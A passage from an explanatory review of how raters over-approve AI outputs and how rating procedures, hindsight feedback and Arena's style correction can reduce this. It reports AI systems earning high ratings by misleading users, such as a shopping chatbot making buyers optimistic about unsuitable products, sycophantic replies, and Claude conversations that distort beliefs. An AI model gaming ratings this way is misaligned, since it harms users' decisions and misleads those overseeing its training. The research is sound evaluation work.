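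An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that people relied too much on AI explanations when checking facts. Quotations seem safer because they leave the conclusion to the rater. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may also have been accurate in many cases where the AI's verdict was wrong. The workers may therefore not have had to resist anything misleading.

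Showing two possible answers instead of one doesn't solve the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to difficult questions, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's top answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

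Jain and colleagues tried a form of debate in which workers saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither helped workers when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They may have ignored the arguments, or the arguments may have cancelled each other out.

AI-written critiques are more direct because they point to possible errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant problems than the best-rated human reviewer, but 92.3% of the human's points were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

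That gap matters more when a rater reads several points at once. If errors are independent and a review makes five points, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.923⁵ ≈ 33%

for the best-rated human. For AI reviewers that are right 82% to 86% of the time, it is between about 52% and 62%. A rater who accepts every criticism will therefore often mark down good work for a fault it doesn't have. The study measured the quality of the critiques, not whether they improve anyone's ratings. On that question, Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

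Experts can resist a wrong AI verdict, at least when they have already formed their own. Dong and colleagues had people with teaching experience score videos before seeing the AI's scores. The raters then disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, and with 10% of the correct scores. But they seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct AI score.

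The best way to use AI help may be to ask people only about the cases where their judgment improves the result. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and used the majority vote of crowd workers when it was not. This method was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences with unaided workers and 91.3% with workers who saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

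In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, seeing the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, now made workers significantly less accurate overall than having no help.

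## Changing what raters are asked, when, and how scores are adjusted

A company can also leave the display as it is and change the rating procedure. It can ask for the rating later, ask different questions, or correct the scores afterwards.

### Rating an answer after using it

People who rate an AI system's output as soon as they see it are partly predicting how useful it will turn out to be. Someone who gives a thumbs up to advice about buying a television is predicting that they will be happy with the television, and the advice influences that prediction. The system can therefore earn a higher rating by making the buyer more optimistic, without giving better advice. Hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the results of using the output, are harder to inflate this way.

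Waiting for real consequences is slow, and bad advice does harm in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulated the consequences. Their main test was a shopping chatbot, and each round had four steps:

1. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.
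2. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. An AI model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The rater sees this outcome, and only then compares the chatbot's service with that of another chatbot conversation.

During training, an AI model also played the customer and the rater. Liang and colleagues measured the real value of each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice that lowest price scored 0.5.

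A small model trained on first-sight ratings reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of the decisions was −0.71, so the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead produced a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher average value, 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, based on a slightly newer model. The participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

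| | Chatbot trained on first-sight ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at first sight (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company relying on first-sight ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. For the first chatbot, these ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision.

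The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies that the researchers had generated in advance, so its 200 participants provide less evidence than a sample of that size normally would. They did not spend their own money, and their "hindsight" was a clear, correct verdict given minutes later. Real consequences are often ambiguous, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck.

### When the simulation is wrong

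Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome. To test this, they replaced the large simulating model with the small model they were training. The average value fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from first-sight ratings.

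This argument works well for random errors. Suppose a good purchase scores +1 and a bad one −1, and the simulation gets 20% of outcomes wrong at random. A good purchase then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and a bad one −0.6, so training still favours good purchases.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the simulation wrongly treats every television of one brand as having 8K resolution, training will reward the chatbot for steering customers to that brand. Similarly, a model simulating code may overlook the same bug as the model that wrote the program, and so predict that the program will work.

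The simulation also has to cover enough of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the error from ignoring later consequences shrinks exponentially as raters see more of the future, though it shrinks more slowly when later consequences count for more. If each week counts 90% as much as the week before, then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the total weight remains after ten weeks, and about 12% after twenty. A rating after one week would miss most of the problems caused by code that is hard to maintain.

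A cheaper approach is to ask raters to imagine the consequences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of advice on well-being, had raters rank four answers while imagining that the person followed the advice for the next few months. This may encourage raters to think beyond tone and style, but the answer can still influence their forecast.

### Approval after people act on an answer

The largest study of real ratings is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. It analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. An AI model flagged conversations in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions, for instance by writing a complete message to a partner.

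All three kinds of flagged conversation had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had gone on to adopt Claude's moral judgement or act on its advice, but it was still above average when the user had adopted a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's rating before and after acting, so this result doesn't prove that people change their minds once they see the consequences. They also used expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", as signs that a user had acted against their own values. Conversations chosen partly because the user regretted something will naturally have low ratings.

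The result for false beliefs has the opposite problem, because the signs of an adopted belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". It still shows that people who act on a false belief don't always discover that it is false. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money, and most still believed what Claude had told them.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that people who choose to press a thumbs button may also differ from other users. The bias in these ratings may not carry over into training. When Sharma and colleagues used one of the company's preference models (also called reward models) to choose among up to 32 answers, this didn't much change how likely the answers were to take over the user's judgement.

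More experience with a system may not correct people's ratings either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Follow-up questions should therefore be about the result ("Did the import lose any records?") rather than whether the user is still satisfied.

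Follow-up ratings can also mislead because many people won't give them. Suppose an AI system's code works for 800 of 1,000 users and fails for 200. If 5% of the first group and 25% of the second answer a follow-up question, the company receives 40 good reports and 50 bad ones. The code would seem to work for 44% of users instead of 80%. It is safer to choose a small random sample of users and try hard to reach all of them than to send everyone a question that most will ignore.

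Companies can also learn from what users write after they get an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that uses complaints such as "I said YES or NO only". The model recalculates how likely each word of its earlier answer is given the complaint, and training discourages the words that have become less likely. Collecting this feedback takes little effort because users write such messages anyway, but the method can correct only mistakes that users notice during the conversation, and a user who hasn't noticed a bug may just say thank you.

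### One overall score or several

When raters give one overall score, nobody can tell how much of it reflects correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score AI outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

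The crowd workers may have missed the factual errors rather than thought them unimportant. They also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and unreliable labels make any effect look smaller than it is.

If raters score correctness, completeness and style separately, a company can decide how much each should count. Suppose answer A scores 2 out of 5 for correctness and 5 for both completeness and style, while answer B scores 5 for correctness and 3 for the other two. A has the higher average (4.0 against 3.7), but B ranks first if the company rejects every answer that scores below 4 for correctness.

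This works only if raters can answer each question independently. The *halo effect*, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgements of individual qualities. If A's polish raises its correctness score from 2 to 4, A passes the company's test and wins after all.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect by showing raters answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers deserved low marks for relevance but should have been about as factually accurate as any others. Raters were instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, yet they reported more factual errors in these answers.

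Asking about accuracy separately didn't remove the influence of tone either. Hosking and colleagues compared crowd workers' judgments with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the AI's answer sounded assertive. The AI models in this study are obsolete, but that matters less than usual because the study tested how people rate answers.

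AI judges have similar problems. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked AI judges for an overall preference and separate scores for correctness, completeness, conciseness, safety and style. Across the models they judged, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score.

Having raters score each criterion separately can help. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had AI models grade student essays on several criteria and measured how strongly the scores were correlated after accounting for essay quality. This correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each model scored one criterion at a time, without seeing its other scores.

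The AI judges showed no more of a halo effect than trained human graders when Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays. An earlier comparison across different essays had suggested that the AI judges showed more, and the human figures changed a lot with the method of calculation, so the question remains open.

For human raters, the equivalent of separate requests would be to have one person judge correctness and another judge style. This stops a style score from directly influencing the correctness score, but the person judging correctness still reads the polished text. Splitting the work also requires more raters, so a company could test on a small sample whether it lowers false approval enough to justify the cost.

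### Choosing between two answers or scoring one

Side-by-side choices avoid the problem that some raters are stricter than others. Sunkavalli's 12 AI judges ranked essays about equally well, as measured by agreement with human scores, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. If one judge scores model A's answers and a stricter judge scores model B's, A gains an unfair advantage. Having each judge compare A with B directly largely cancels out the difference in strictness.

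This matters less for well-trained people. On another set of essays, Sunkavalli found that the AI judges' average scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of trained human graders. People who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons have no such training, so their strictness probably varies more.

The evidence on whether human raters should compare outputs or score them separately is mixed. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) cites earlier work in which side-by-side choices were simpler and produced more agreement than separate scores. Hosking and colleagues cite a study that found the most agreement when people saw several outputs together but scored each on its own. Neither result shows which format is more accurate, since raters misled by the same confident summary will also agree.

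AI judges seem to make more mistakes when they compare answers side by side than when they score each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features distracted them more in comparisons, and that they avoided declaring ties even between answers of identical quality. People might behave differently, because a second answer can reveal an error in the first. For example, if only one of two programs handles duplicate names, a rater who sees both can notice that duplicates need checking.

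A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether the better one is acceptable. Arena partly solves this by letting voters say that both answers are bad. A company that wants to know its false approval rate should ask raters both which answer is better and whether each would be safe to use as it is.

### Time limits, pay and "I cannot tell"

Raters with little time have to rely on whatever they can judge quickly. The students who checked programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment used nearly all their ten minutes on average, so many probably ran out of time. No group had a longer limit, so the experiment can't show how much more they would have caught.

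Testing several time limits on outputs with known verdicts would show whether extra time helps raters on a particular task. If the false approval rate falls from 45% to 25% when raters have thirty minutes instead of ten, the extra time may be worth paying for. If it stays at 45%, raters need better evidence instead.

Paying people for accuracy does not reliably improve their judgements. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had apparently taken from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. One earlier study found that performance pay increased engagement, but two others found no effect. Wen and colleagues also paid evaluators more for correct judgements, but the evaluators still approved many wrong outputs.

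Requiring extra work had a clearer effect. When participants had to supply the right figure after flagging an error, they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. Many rating forms create the same incentive to accept answers by asking for an explanation only when the rater rejects one. Asking for a one-sentence justification of every verdict would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal.

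Attitudes towards AI predicted accuracy better than any other factor in the experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A company that recruits its raters from enthusiastic users may therefore get worse judgements, however much it pays them.

An "I cannot tell" option keeps some guesses out of the data. The rating form in *Play Favorites* (2025) asks about completeness, conciseness and correctness separately, and lets raters say that they don't have enough information to judge correctness. Suppose 100 people judge a wrong answer without this option. Twenty find the error. The other 80 guess, and because the answer sounds confident, 56 of them approve it and 24 reject it. The answer gets 56% approval, all of it from people who guessed.

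Suppose half of the 80 realise they are guessing and choose "I cannot tell". That leaves 28 approvals and 32 rejections, so approval falls to 47%. The option can't help the other half, who don't realise they are guessing. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations raised people's confidence, so such explanations may make this group larger.

The pay for each response determines when raters benefit from choosing "I cannot tell". If a correct verdict earns 10 cents, a wrong one nothing and "I cannot tell" 7 cents, raters earn the most on average by choosing "I cannot tell" whenever they are less than 70% sure. The company needs some outputs with known verdicts to pay raters this way, because paying them for agreeing with the majority would also reward them for repeating the majority's mistakes.

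When many raters couldn't judge an output, the company should also send it to someone with more time or expertise. If it discards these outputs, it will train and test its models mostly on work that is easy to check.

### Subtracting the effect of style

Public voting sites can't easily train their voters or pay them for accuracy, so they try to correct the results instead. Arena's style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and B are two models, then

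log-odds that A beats B = (skill of A − skill of B) + β × (style difference).

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method when this research group ran Arena, measures the difference in length as

(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer),

and then rescales it so that different features are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 600 and 200 words differ by 0.5, while answers of 520 and 500 words differ by only 0.02. Headings, lists and bold text each get a similar measure and their own β.

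A computer estimates the skills and βs together from the votes. It can separate a model's skill from the effect of length, for example, because the same model sometimes writes a longer answer than its opponent and sometimes a shorter one. LMSYS found a β of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, with answers that are two units longer on the rescaled measure. The log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405, and length contributes 2 × 0.249 = 0.498. So

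skill of A − skill of B = 0.405 − 0.498 ≈ −0.093,

which corresponds to a 48% chance of winning if the answers were equally long. A drops below B.

Some of the changes to the real ranking were large. These are the ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, with ties allowed:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
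| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The models are long out of date, but the table shows how much correcting for style can change a ranking. Two small models had ranked above several larger ones partly because of how their answers looked.

### Cues that the formula leaves out

Style control corrects only for features that somebody has measured. The first version did not correct for tone or emoji. When Arena later added them, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Developers who know which features the site corrects for can also turn to others, such as confident wording or agreement with the user.

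*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged the same answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. For answers that appeared gradually, extra waiting time had no detectable effect on votes. A rival voting site, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for loading time, length and formatting. But a correction for time alone could miss the effect of gradual display.

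Leaving out a feature can also distort the estimates for the features that are included. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the β for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, but to 8th when it controlled only for formatting.

### Style that reflects quality

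The opposite mistake is to remove credit for something that voters were right to reward. LMSYS notes that a worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The formula can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful explanation that made the answer long.

In the example above, the correction subtracted 0.498 from model A's advantage. Suppose half of the effect of length comes from useful content. Then the correction should subtract only 0.249, and

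skill of A − skill of B = 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156.

A would then win 54% of the votes after a fair correction and should stay ahead of B. Either model can come first on the same votes, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with those votes.

An experiment that varied only length could test it. Until someone runs one, a voting site should publish both rankings and treat a model's position as uncertain if it differs a lot between them. Using the correction in training is riskier, because a model can learn to leave out useful explanations. This kind of overcorrection probably explains why some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against long answers.

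### When the rater cannot check the answer

If voters can't tell which of two answers is correct, their votes contain no information about correctness for a statistical correction to recover. If they choose purely by style, for example, the log-odds are β × (style difference). Subtracting this term removes the misleading ranking but leaves every model tied, even if some are correct more often.

Changing the questions helps slightly more, because raters who realise they can't judge an answer can say so. Someone else then has to check whether the answer is right.

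Of the three changes, only delaying the rating can give the rater new information about whether the answer was right. A shop owner who can't read code may notice a month later that the program has merged the records of two customers with the same name. The owner can then give a useful rating of the program without understanding the mistake in the code.

Asking raters again later helps only if the mistake has consequences that they notice and connect to the answer. Someone who receives a false account of a historical event may never come across anything that contradicts it, in which case asking them again after a year won't make their rating more accurate.
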